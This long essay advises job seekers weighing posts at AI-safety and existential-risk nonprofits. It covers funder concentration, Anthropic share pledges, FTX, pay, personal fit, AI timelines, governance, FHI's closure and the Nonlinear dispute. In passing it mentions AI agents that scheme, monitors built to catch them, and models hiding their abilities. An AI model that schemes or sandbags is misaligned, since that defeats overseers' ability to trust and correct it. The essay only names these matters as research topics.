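In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant yet, $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that uses AI to speed up theoretical research on alignment. Resolution was founded in June, according to Pirate Wires' *resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *announcing our usd160m grant from coefficient giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient is its only funder for now, and decided on the grant six weeks after the two organisations first spoke.

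These terms give Resolution a strong reason to fill its posts and may tempt it to lower its standards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had nearly 30 staff after a couple of months and was looking for a chief operating officer. The announcement doesn't state how many years the money should last. If each employee cost $500,000 a year including computing (a guess), the guaranteed part would support 30 people for about seven years but 100 people for only two. A candidate should ask which is closer to the plan.

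Other grants were large by the field's earlier standards. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It also approved $10 million for an institute that would bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea.

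A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This probably helps good projects start sooner, but it also gives colleagues fewer chances to notice that a plan is bad or that a founder can't manage people.

Coefficient Giving is also trying to create new employers through *Project Tailwind* (2026), which invites founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations. The funder particularly hopes to attract people who now work at frontier AI developers. The first employees of such an organisation can have a lot of influence, but the organisation may have no reserves and only one donor so far. The length of its first grant therefore matters more than it would at a charity with ten years of accounts.

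### The Anthropic money

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, a stake worth $112 billion at that price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

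The value of the pledge has changed a lot. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated about $38 billion from a private valuation of the company. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used a later private price in October. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and had reached about $73 by 27 November, according to onvista's *Anthropic* (2026). The last two rows below apply those share prices to the $112 billion figure.

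| Date in 2026 | Price used | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Private valuation of $380 billion | $38 billion |
| October | Latest private share price | Nearly $80 billion |
| 18 November | $83 | $112 billion |
| 19 November | $111.50 | About $150 billion |
| By 27 November | About $73 | About $98 billion |

Anthropic's employees may matter more to small nonprofits than the founders do, because thousands of them can each choose what to support. About half pledge shares to charity through a scheme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Canelakes reports that TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the matching shares at about $53 billion, at a share price of $95.

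Most of this money can't reach charities yet. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first results as a listed company, early in 2027. After that, they must schedule sales in advance, many of them at least 60 days ahead. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The founders have to wait longer, with up to 29% of their holdings released no later than mid-May 2027 and the rest by mid-November, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

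A nonprofit may have to wait for money even after a donor has given it away, because many donors first put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the tax deduction immediately but has no yearly minimum for grants. A group that plans to pay new staff with Anthropic money in January 2027 is mostly relying on people who aren't yet free to give it.

Anthropic itself has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Despite its name, the fund is a company that Anthropic owns. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* mentions the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of the money. Anthropic hasn't announced when the fund will start spending, so the fund is a poor reason to expect more jobs at existential-risk nonprofits soon.

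### FTX and the MacArthur Foundation

The field has already lost one major donor suddenly. The Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and aimed to give away up to $1 billion that year. By September it had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November as FTX collapsed, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

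After FTX went bankrupt, some organisations that had hired people expecting FTX grants never received all the money they had been promised. Others had to consider returning grants they had already spent, because FTX's bankruptcy managers tried to recover money for its creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million. Groups with no FTX grant suffered too, because Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area while it worked out how to respond.

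Anthropic sells a product that people pay for, and its employees earned their shares legally. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that their donations, unlike FTX's, would not be clawed back if the AI industry collapsed. But a nonprofit could still lose money it is expecting. If Anthropic's share price fell by 80%, a nonprofit that had signed a five-year lease in anticipation of gifts would be in much the same trouble as an FTX grantee whose promised grant was never paid.

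The MacArthur Foundation left nuclear policy in a more orderly way, announcing the decision in 2021 and making its last grants in 2023. By a commonly quoted estimate, it had supplied around half of the private money in the field. Its grantees had time to look for other donors, but there were too few. Foundations spend tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear policy worldwide, whereas Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety work in August 2026 alone.

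Someone who can persuade a new foundation to fund nuclear policy might do more good than another analyst, because the money would pay for people who already have the expertise.

### Is it bad to depend on one funder?

Raising money takes time that directors could spend on the work. An organisation with ten donors may write ten applications and ten annual reports, each with different requirements. One donor who understands the plan can decide in weeks, pay for three years and support an idea that a committee of ten would have weakened. A new organisation often could not exist without a single large donor.

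Groups that share a donor can all inherit its mistakes. If Coefficient's grantmakers wrongly dismiss an approach, its supporters have few other places to seek $10 million, so disputes over Coefficient's decisions matter more than they would with a smaller funder. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder may also have ordinary reasons to reject an organisation, and Coefficient openly turns down many good proposals.

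Adding donors doesn't necessarily make an organisation's funding much more secure, because the donors can all be exposed to the same risk. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, and Anthropic employees' wealth depends on Anthropic's, so bad news for the AI industry could reduce both at once. An AI charity with eight such donors may be less secure than one with two whose fortunes come from unrelated businesses.

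The share of income that comes from one donor matters less to a candidate than to the director, because a candidate also needs to know when the grant ends. A two-year post at an organisation that gets 90% of its income from one donor may be safe if the grant has three years left. A permanent post could be riskier if the organisation gets 40% of its income from a donor whose grant ends in four months.

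### Evaluators and AI fortunes

The problem is different for nonprofits that judge AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI increasingly depends on how highly investors value frontier AI companies. One of Stan's examples is Redwood, a Coefficient grantee that helped investigate OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Stan also reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

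Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. According to Forbes India, the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, and it was worth an estimated $500 million that November. The stake was then a small part of their fortune of more than $20 billion, but it has probably grown several times over since. The couple own no part of OpenAI. If the stake influenced Redwood at all, it could have made Redwood too harsh on OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, rather than too gentle, but nobody has produced evidence of either.

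A more direct conflict would arise if Anthropic's employees paid for evaluations of Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that its staff could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might review the company. An evaluator could then hesitate to publish something that would offend its donors or reduce the value of their gifts. METR avoids this by refusing money from AI companies and their staff.

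Some evaluators are less strict. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, has an AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants, including Apollo Research, which used its grant to build monitors for AI agents that scheme.

The defence of such funding is that governments pay for little of this work, and charities that refused all money connected with AI could investigate much less. Cash donations also create less of a conflict of interest than donated shares that a charity keeps. An evaluator holding $5 million in Anthropic shares would lose money by publishing a damaging report about the company, whereas one that received $5 million in cash would have no stake in the share price.

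On balance, METR's rule seems worthwhile for an organisation whose main product is judgments that people need to trust. A group that develops safeguards needs it less, because other researchers can test a safeguard regardless of who paid for it. Someone considering a job at an evaluator can ask whether it accepts donations from employees of the companies it examines, how quickly it sells donated shares, and whether a donor has ever seen a report before publication.

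### Advisers and journalists with the same funders

The people who advise job seekers often depend on the same donors as the employers. Coefficient has long been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and it also supports BlueDot. It refers readers to both in its post on scaling up.

News coverage has similar funding ties. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder and that Longview has donated to its publisher, Tarbell. It still printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, so the funding doesn't prevent all criticism, but outsiders can't tell which stories an editor decided not to pursue.

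A candidate could read about Resolution in Transformer, find the vacancy on 80,000 Hours' job board and discuss it with a teacher at BlueDot, and everyone they heard from would work for an organisation that receives Coefficient's money. Resolution may still be an excellent place to work, but before accepting, it would be worth talking to a researcher at a university or an AI company who knows the subject and has never needed a grant from Coefficient.

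## Personal fit, pay and career capital

Two people can reasonably answer the same job offer differently, because one may be much better at the work, need less money, or have more to gain from spending a few years somewhere else first.

### What personal fit means

Personal fit is how well a particular person is likely to perform in a particular role. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines it as the person's long-term productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Someone who would produce 12 units of work a year where others would average 8 has a fit of 1.5. Multiplying the job's average impact by this ratio gives a rough estimate of the person's own impact. If the job's average impact is negative, someone with a higher fit would do more harm.

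Interest in a subject is only weak evidence of fit. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* summarises research in which the match between a person's interests and their job correlates at just 0.24 with performance. Someone may love reading about nuclear strategy and still be slow at writing the two-page memos that Senate aides need. The forum post *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* therefore advises people to find high-impact careers first and then ask which would suit them. A commenter replied that this is very hard for anyone who has spent their adult life on one cause. Enjoyment still matters, since few people work hard for ten years at something they dislike.

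Personal fit differs from general talent. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after another firm hired them, which suggests that they owed part of their success to their old team. Fit also differs from agreement with an organisation's mission, since a press officer who is deeply worried about extinction can still be bad at talking to journalists.

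A high fit alone doesn't determine who should take a job. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* points out that fit measures absolute advantage, and that people who coordinate should also consider comparative advantage. This applies, for example, to a policy analyst who could also run a virus laboratory.

### Does great fit multiply output tenfold?

80,000 Hours claims that someone who finds a role with great personal fit "could easily achieve ten times as much". The evidence doesn't support so large a difference for most jobs.

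*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) estimates how much output varies between workers. Excluding sales jobs, the standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex. So in a very complex job, a worker who is better than five in six colleagues produces roughly one and a half times the average. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker would almost never produce ten times the average, because that is almost 19 standard deviations above it.

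A later review, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), found that in many regular jobs the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of all output (per person, about 2.5 times the average), and the top 1% produce 3% to 4% (three to four times the average).

Output is more unequal in research. In one study of expert performance that 80,000 Hours quotes, the top tenth of people made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made 15%. Each person in the top tenth therefore contributed, on average, about five times as much as the average person in the study and about 17 times as much as someone in the bottom half. Great fit could multiply a researcher's output tenfold, but only compared with a poor fit.

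People disagree about how much of this gap reflects ability. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they counted articles in five leading journals in each of 54 fields. In every field, a distribution with a few extreme performers fitted the counts better than a normal curve. They sensibly left out supervisors' ratings, because employers often tell supervisors to make their ratings follow a normal curve. But many office jobs are usually judged by ratings, so the study provides little evidence about those jobs.

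Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance. Prizes and publications can turn a small lead into a large one. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* makes the same point about authors who stay on the bestseller list 25 times longer than the median author there. The commenter suspects that these authors and their marketing teams are only slightly better, but that the winner takes most of the sales.

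Small differences in skill can produce large differences in results when a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. With 20 steps, someone who gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds 12% of the time. At 95% per step, the success rate is 36%.

Luck also affects people's results, and nobody can predict it when choosing a career. 80,000 Hours thinks that the predictable differences in people's performance are smaller than their past results suggest, though still large in science, where teenagers' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict their later publications. Hiring research suggests how much smaller the predictable differences are. If candidates' scores have a correlation of 0.4 with job performance, those who score two standard deviations above average will perform, on average, only 0.8 standard deviations above it, which in a very complex job means about 38%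 more output.

With an excellent fit, a few researchers and founders could produce ten times as much as average ones. An accountant or programme manager with an excellent fit is more likely to produce 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as an average one. That smaller difference is enough to decide between two similar organisations, but it won't make up for joining one whose work hardly reduces the risk.

### Testing fit cheaply

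80,000 Hours recommends ranking the options first, even very roughly, then asking what information would change the order and starting with the quickest tests. Reading about a role takes two to five hours. Talking to someone who does it takes about two, and it helps to ask what they did hour by hour yesterday, because people often picture a job's status and forget its paperwork. Getting an outside view from a friend takes another two hours. Talking to three more people in the field and reading a book or two takes about 20 hours.

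One expert's opinion is a poor predictor of personal fit, so 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five. A track record helps if the comparison is fair. For example, if someone was in the top quarter of their graduate class and roughly the best half of the class went into academia, they could expect to be in roughly the top half of academics. Their prospects are a little worse if some of their success was luck.

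The next step is a project of one to four weeks. A would-be policy analyst could write a memo on who the new DNA screening policy leaves out and ask a former official to criticise the memo. An engineer could reproduce a published test of an AI model, and someone considering operations could organise a weekend workshop. The project is a much more informative test of fit if someone who hires for such jobs sees the result.

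Applying for jobs is also a way to test your fit, and some employers pay applicants for part of the process. According to its *Careers* page, METR pays candidates for work tests and a trial that typically lasts about two days, subject to visa and other restrictions.

A fellowship is a longer test of fit, and it makes most sense once shorter tests have gone well. GovAI runs two three-month fellowships a year in London, according to its *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. Three months is long enough for someone to find out whether they can still think of useful questions in the tenth week.

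It makes sense to stop testing personal fit once the best guess about which role to take stops changing. The first year in a job is still a test of fit. A headhunting firm that 80,000 Hours cites found that around 40% of the senior people it had placed were gone within 18 months.

### Pay

The table compares figures from two METR listings, *Platform Engineer, Application Security* and *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, with those from two Anthropic listings, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026). GovAI's figures come from its *Research Scholar* listing and a research fellow advert on Escape the City, a job site. The Oxford Martin School post is a two-year university job for an AI researcher, with applications due in November 2026. AIM, a British charity incubator, doesn't focus on existential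 risk but publishes an unusually detailed pay policy.

| Employer | Role | Place | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Security engineer | Berkeley | $328,000 to $579,000 |
| METR | Evaluation staff | Berkeley | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | San Francisco | $350,000 to $500,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher | London | £250,000 to £270,000 |
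| Escape the City (GovAI) | Research fellow | Washington | $134,500 to $170,000 |
| Escape the City (GovAI) | Research fellow | London | £84,000 to £103,500 |
| GovAI | Research scholar | London or Washington | £75,000 to £103,500 |
| Oxford Martin School | AI researcher | Oxford | £40,178 to £48,700 |
| AIM | Any full-time post | London | £40,000 to £90,000 |

METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and the two adverts in the table largely support this, though an older METR research advert offered much less, $158,000 to $276,000. Nonprofits also can't offer shares, which can be worth far more than the salary at a company like Anthropic, whose value roughly quadrupled during 2026.

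The pay gap between employers is much wider in Britain. The bottom of Anthropic's London salary range is more than twice the top of GovAI's and about five times the top of Oxford's. GovAI's posts cover policy as well as technical work, so many of its researchers couldn't get the Anthropic salary. The Oxford post requires doctoral-level expertise in a technical area such as machine learning, so someone qualified for it might be able to.

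Support staff can also earn a lot at the richer nonprofits. An earlier METR advert, *Head of People*, offered $275,000 to $315,000, or roughly $180,000 to $240,000 for a less senior person with a narrower job. Averages for American nonprofits are no guide to a particular offer in this field. In older official figures cited by 80,000 Hours, companies paid 13% to 22% more than nonprofits for the same occupation, except in office support, where pay was about the same.

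Several of these adverts are undated, and some are copies on job boards, so a candidate should check the current pay range. None is from a biosecurity or nuclear group. A nonprofit's Form 990 lists what it paid its leaders and best-paid staff, which helps where adverts give no figures.

Low pay affects who can take a job. AIM sets salaries by need, ignoring seniority and performance. Until 2026, nearly all its staff earned about £42,000 to £55,000. In an April 2026 survey, 47% said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 35% said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay didn't change. AIM has twenty-odd staff, so each percentage represents a handful of people. AIM had also lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a gap of about £5,000. It had hoped low pay would select for commitment,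 but concluded that it selects partly for people with savings or a well-paid partner. After AIM widened the range and let employees name the salary they needed, average pay rose by roughly £10,000, well short of the maximum.

### Benefits, visas and contracts

Benefits can add a good deal to the salary. METR gives 21 weeks of parental leave and matches pension contributions up to 8% of pay, which is worth up to $20,000 a year on a $250,000 salary. GovAI's research fellows get health insurance and a £5,000 yearly wellbeing budget, according to Escape the City.

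For someone who needs a visa, the legal form of the employer can matter more than the pay. Most American companies must win a place in an annual lottery to hire a foreigner on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. METR can probably sponsor a "cap-exempt" H-1B, which avoids the lottery, though an employee who later moves to an ordinary company would usually have to enter it. GovAI sponsors visas in Britain, but only in exceptional cases in the United States. Anthropic sponsors visas, though not for every role and candidate.

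Few of these jobs are fully remote. METR expects technical staff to be in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, while Anthropic asks staff to be in the office at least a quarter of the time. GovAI prefers people based in London or Washington but considers those elsewhere.

Contracts can be short even at well-known organisations. GovAI's *Research Fellow* describes a two-year term that GovAI may renew. GovAI's *Visiting Position* describes a 12-month term for research scholars that can't be renewed, although they can apply for a longer post afterwards. Anyone moving a family abroad for a 12-month contract should include the cost of moving back.

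### Satisfaction, stress and burnout

There seems to be no good public survey of burnout at existential-risk nonprofits. The closest evidence on job satisfaction is a Brookings Institution survey of American nonprofits in general, cited by 80,000 Hours. It found that 58% of nonprofit employees were very satisfied with their jobs, compared with 44% in companies and 49% in the federal government. Three quarters of nonprofit employees strongly disagreed that their work was boring, compared with fewer than three in five elsewhere.

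American nonprofits include hospitals and universities, so these results may not apply to a team of eight that studies AI models. The nonprofit employees studied also wouldn't include people who had burned out and left. 80,000 Hours has the impression that staff at effective nonprofits are highly motivated and satisfied, but it encourages people to take such jobs and is a nonprofit itself.

Small nonprofits often have vague job descriptions and loose management, which some people find stressful. Work on extinction risk may add to the strain, because it's hard to justify taking a weekend off if you think the next few years will decide humanity's future. The same belief can also make dull work feel worthwhile. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so an applicant will learn more by talking to two people who recently left the organisation than from any survey.

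### Is it better to start in the private sector?

Career capital means the skills, connections, credentials and savings that make later work more effective. 80,000 Hours also includes character, because colleagues who care about doing good make a person less likely to stop caring.

80,000 Hours has discouraged most people from starting their careers at nonprofits. It argued that selective companies such as consultancies often train people better and give them credentials that any employer recognises, and that people move from companies to nonprofits more often than the other way. For its review, it interviewed five leaders of international development charities that GiveWell recommends. Most agreed that graduates should build skills at such companies first, though "most" may mean only three or four people. Their experience was in running programmes such as malaria net distribution, which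 has little in common with investigating an AI model.

Their advice still makes sense for some roles. METR wants at least seven years of relevant experience for its security post, and hardly anyone could have gained that inside AI safety. The field's shortage of senior operations staff also favours people who have managed a growing organisation elsewhere. In a review written largely in 2017, 80,000 Hours found that most managers at effective altruist organisations were around 30 and offered little formal training. It also warned that connections made there would lose value if the movement stopped growing.

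The argument is weaker for a researcher. Few consultancies teach people how to catch a model hiding its abilities, and contacts in nuclear security are more useful for preventing nuclear war than contacts in finance. People can also save plenty on METR's salaries, though not on Oxford's. Young organisations can give people responsibility early. 80,000 Hours describes one employee who joined the Centre for Effective Altruism in early 2015 and was running a new division by August 2016. People given responsibility this early learn a lot if somebody experienced checks their work, but may pick up bad habits otherwise.

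A graduate with an offer from a well-run evaluator has little reason to spend two years in consulting first, especially as employers expect AI to reduce their need for junior technical staff. But someone who wants to run a nonprofit's finances should probably start at a company, and a future policy specialist may learn most in government.

### How AI timelines change the answer

Training pays only if enough time remains to use it. Suppose a person has T useful years left, and two years of full-time training would raise their later output by 50%. Starting work now produces T units, while training first produces 1.5(T − 2). Training first is better when:

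1.5(T − 2) > T, so 0.5T > 3, so T > 6

With exactly six years left, the two choices are equally good. The threshold falls to four years if training doubles output and rises to ten if training adds only 25%. It also falls to four if the person does work half as useful as a full job while training, which favours jobs where people learn as they work.

Some forecasts made in 2026 are shorter than six years and others are longer. In May, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system around October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming such AI arrives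 before 2100. The table counts years from the end of 2026 and assumes a person's useful work ends on the forecast date.

| Forecast | Useful years | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, end of 2028 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Metaculus, October 2032 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2050 | 23 | 23 | 31.5 |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute's experts were forecasting AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI system might automate AI research long before it reached that level. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work, so a forecaster can accept the results and still expect a long delay.

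People who are unsure of the date would do better to compare the average result of each choice across the possible dates than to plan for the middle one. Suppose someone thinks three and 20 useful years are equally likely. Starting now gives an average of 11.5 units and training first gives 14.25, because training gains more in the long case than it loses in the short one. Starting now becomes better only if a year's work in the short case is worth almost five times as much as one in the long case. Some people in AI safety think it could be worth that much, because others would have so little time to join.

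Someone's work may stop being useful before advanced AI arrives, if a model can already do that job, or it may stay useful long afterwards. A nuclear analyst who expects arms control to need much the same skills in 2045 can reasonably spend two years on a degree. A biologist who thinks AI will make engineered pathogens much easier to build within three years has as much reason to hurry as anyone at METR.

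## How well the organisation is run and whom it answers to

Someone can suit a job well and still waste two years in it because of bad management. Bad management tends to last longer at a small nonprofit, since there is less to expose it. A restaurant that serves bad food soon loses customers, but a nonprofit's donors don't use its work themselves and learn about it largely from reports its own staff write. In existential risk work, nobody can check those reports against the final outcome.

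Founders also have unusual freedom. The same person may choose the research, hire the staff, write the budget and recruit the board. An employee with a terrible manager can ask to change teams at a company of 5,000, but in a team of six that manager may be the director. 80,000 Hours notes that nonprofit staff often get less supervision than staff at large companies or in government, and have to invent procedures for their own tasks. Some people love this, but it means that the outcome of a sick-pay request or a complaint may depend on one person's mood.

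80,000 Hours treats team quality as a multiplier on how promising the programme is and how far it can grow. A team that achieves half of what a good plan allows halves the plan's value. A strong team is also more likely to switch when a better plan comes along.

### Competence, integrity and accountability

A competent organisation hires sensibly, finishes projects and pays people on time. An organisation with integrity tells the truth and keeps its promises, even when doing so is against its interests. An accountable organisation answers to someone who can discover problems and force a change.

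An organisation can have one of these qualities without the others. An honest and brilliant founder whom nobody can dismiss may do well for years, until they are wrong about something important. A charity can publish perfect accounts, obey an independent board and achieve nothing. But candidates often assume that people who do excellent research will also write fair contracts.

### What a board does

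The board of directors (the trustees, in a British charity) has final authority over a nonprofit. It appoints and can dismiss the director, sets the director's pay and approves the budget. These powers are useful only if board members know what is happening and are willing to act.

On Form 990, the American tax return for charities, an organisation reports how many of its voting directors are independent. Roughly, directors qualify if they aren't paid officers or employees, earn no more than $10,000 a year from the charity as contractors, and have no reportable business with it, personally or through family. A large donor or a close friend of the founder can still count as independent.

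Suppose an AI safety group has five directors: the founder, a grantmaker from its main funder, the founder's former housemate, a researcher who hopes for a grant from the same funder, and a retired lawyer from outside the field. Everyone but the founder would probably count as independent. If the founder started bullying staff, dismissing the founder would take three votes. The housemate would risk a friendship by voting for dismissal, and the researcher might wait to see what the grantmaker wanted. The grantmaker has power because the funder can stop paying, but may also have staked their reputation on the founder. The lawyer could vote freely but would probably be the last to hear about the problem.

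In small fields, board members often know the staff, because most people who understand the work know the people doing it. A board of strangers to the field would be easy to mislead. A reasonable compromise is a board that includes some experts and at least two directors whose income and friendships are outside the field, and that meets regularly without the founder. Formal independence also means little if directors hold conflicting roles, which is the main complaint about the OpenAI Foundation's board.

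### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and its use of grants. The two fullest accounts of its closure are *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Ough, and *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), who worked there for most of its existence and warns that his account is not unbiased. Both rely heavily on former staff. Oxford gave Ough only a short general statement, so its side is mostly missing.

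FHI grew from a director and three researchers to about 40 staff. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to Sandberg, much of this went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later froze hiring. An FHI administrator counted 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The hiring freeze began in 2020 and also covered fundraising. GovAI, then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions.

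Every former employee Ough spoke to believed that the freezes and similar measures were meant to throttle the institute. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of the faculty's grievances were tiny. For example, staff travelled without risk assessments, and FHI forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, leaving the faculty with the bill.

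The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI also employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Ough notes that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research centre, had survived under the same faculty. This suggests that the rules alone didn't cause FHI to close, though they may have hindered an unconventional institute much more.

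Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Nick Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this set the institute back by about a year. Sandberg accepts much of the criticism. He writes that FHI invested too little in university politics and "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure as it grew.

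In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues. When his colleagues asked about FHI's future, the university refused to talk to them, on the grounds that this was a matter for Bostrom as director. In August it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. One researcher learned of the closure from an IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. The university told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the decision.

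In 2019, a candidate could have asked FHI's operations staff how long it took to hire someone or spend a grant. By late 2021, a candidate who asked around could have learned of the freeze, GovAI's departure and Cotton-Barratt's resignation, though probably not of his letter. A candidate could also have asked who would run FHI if Bostrom were unavailable, even though few could have foreseen the email.

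Applicants would also have done well to ask how often FHI renewed contracts. Sandberg guesses that FHI offered about 30% of the people it hired an extension to their first contract, which usually lasted two or three years. It used short contracts partly because firing people at the university was almost impossible. A two-year post there in 2018 could still have been an excellent choice, since many of its junior researchers went on to do important work elsewhere. Planning a whole career around the institute would have been riskier.

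### The dispute over Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a small organisation, started in 2021, that has run and incubated projects in and around AI safety. Its core members were Kat Woods, her partner Emerson Spartz and his brother Drew. They travelled the world together, and two employees lived and travelled with them for several months until mid-2022. Emerson Spartz paid for much of the work himself, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $599,000 in early 2022. A grant from a respected funder shows little about working conditions, because grantmakers mostly assess plans.

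On 7 September 2023, Ben Pace, who had managed a shared office for people in the field, published the complaints of the two employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023). He had spent 100 to 200 hours investigating, and concluded that they had suffered low pay, isolation and a justified fear of retaliation. He warned readers that he had mostly searched for negative information. After publication, he paid each woman $5,000.

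Nonlinear replied on 12 December with a long rebuttal and an appendix of about 200 pages. It rejected almost every accusation as false, misleading or an exaggeration of something normal. The table compares the two accounts on points that matter to an employee.

| Subject | Pace's account | Nonlinear's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 a month plus living costs, with no legal employment | A package worth about $70,000 a year, with a written contract |
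| Living apart | The founders refused requests for separate accommodation | Alice lived and worked apart for two of her four months |
| Social contact | The founders discouraged time with "low value people", including family | Staff could invite guests, and Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two of her five months |
| Driving | Chloe drove without a licence on errands, under pressure | Chloe wanted to drive, and the founders offered to pay for taxis |
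| Speaking out | The founders intimidated both women into silence | Woods warned Alice that she would defend herself against false claims |

Neither account is neutral. Nonlinear asked for a week to present its evidence before publication and threatened to sue when Pace refused, but it never sued. The extra week might have prevented some errors. For example, Pace wrote that Alice was the only person to go through Nonlinear's incubator, but Nonlinear counts six others. Nonlinear also points out that only two of its 21 employees complained, but by Pace's count those two were the only employees who worked with the founders in person. So remote staff could have had a good experience even if the people who shared a house with the founders did not.

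Even the facts both sides accept show a problem with the job. Chloe's cash pay was $1,000 a month, and her employers covered her rent, food and travel. Nonlinear valued these benefits at about $58,000 of the $70,000 package, so roughly five sixths of her pay was in a form she couldn't save, send home or use to support herself after leaving. It remains contested whether the founders intended to control the two women, whether they could in practice live apart, and whether Woods's message to Alice was a threat or a fair warning.

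Someone applying to Nonlinear in early 2022 could have learned most of what the two sides agree on by reading the contract and asking about the accommodation. They could also have found harsh online reviews of Emerson Spartz's former company, though many were written after he sold it, and Nonlinear says the company's ratings were good overall. An anonymous forum thread about Nonlinear appeared only later that year. Nonlinear says the forum's moderators eventually banned someone for using fake accounts in that thread, which is a good reason not to treat agreement among anonymous commenters as confirmation.

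When Pace was deciding whether to let Woods visit his office in 2023, the references she had listed were positive, but someone she hadn't listed gave a strongly negative one. It was too vague and second-hand to support a firm conclusion, but it would have been a good reason to ask to speak to a former employee.

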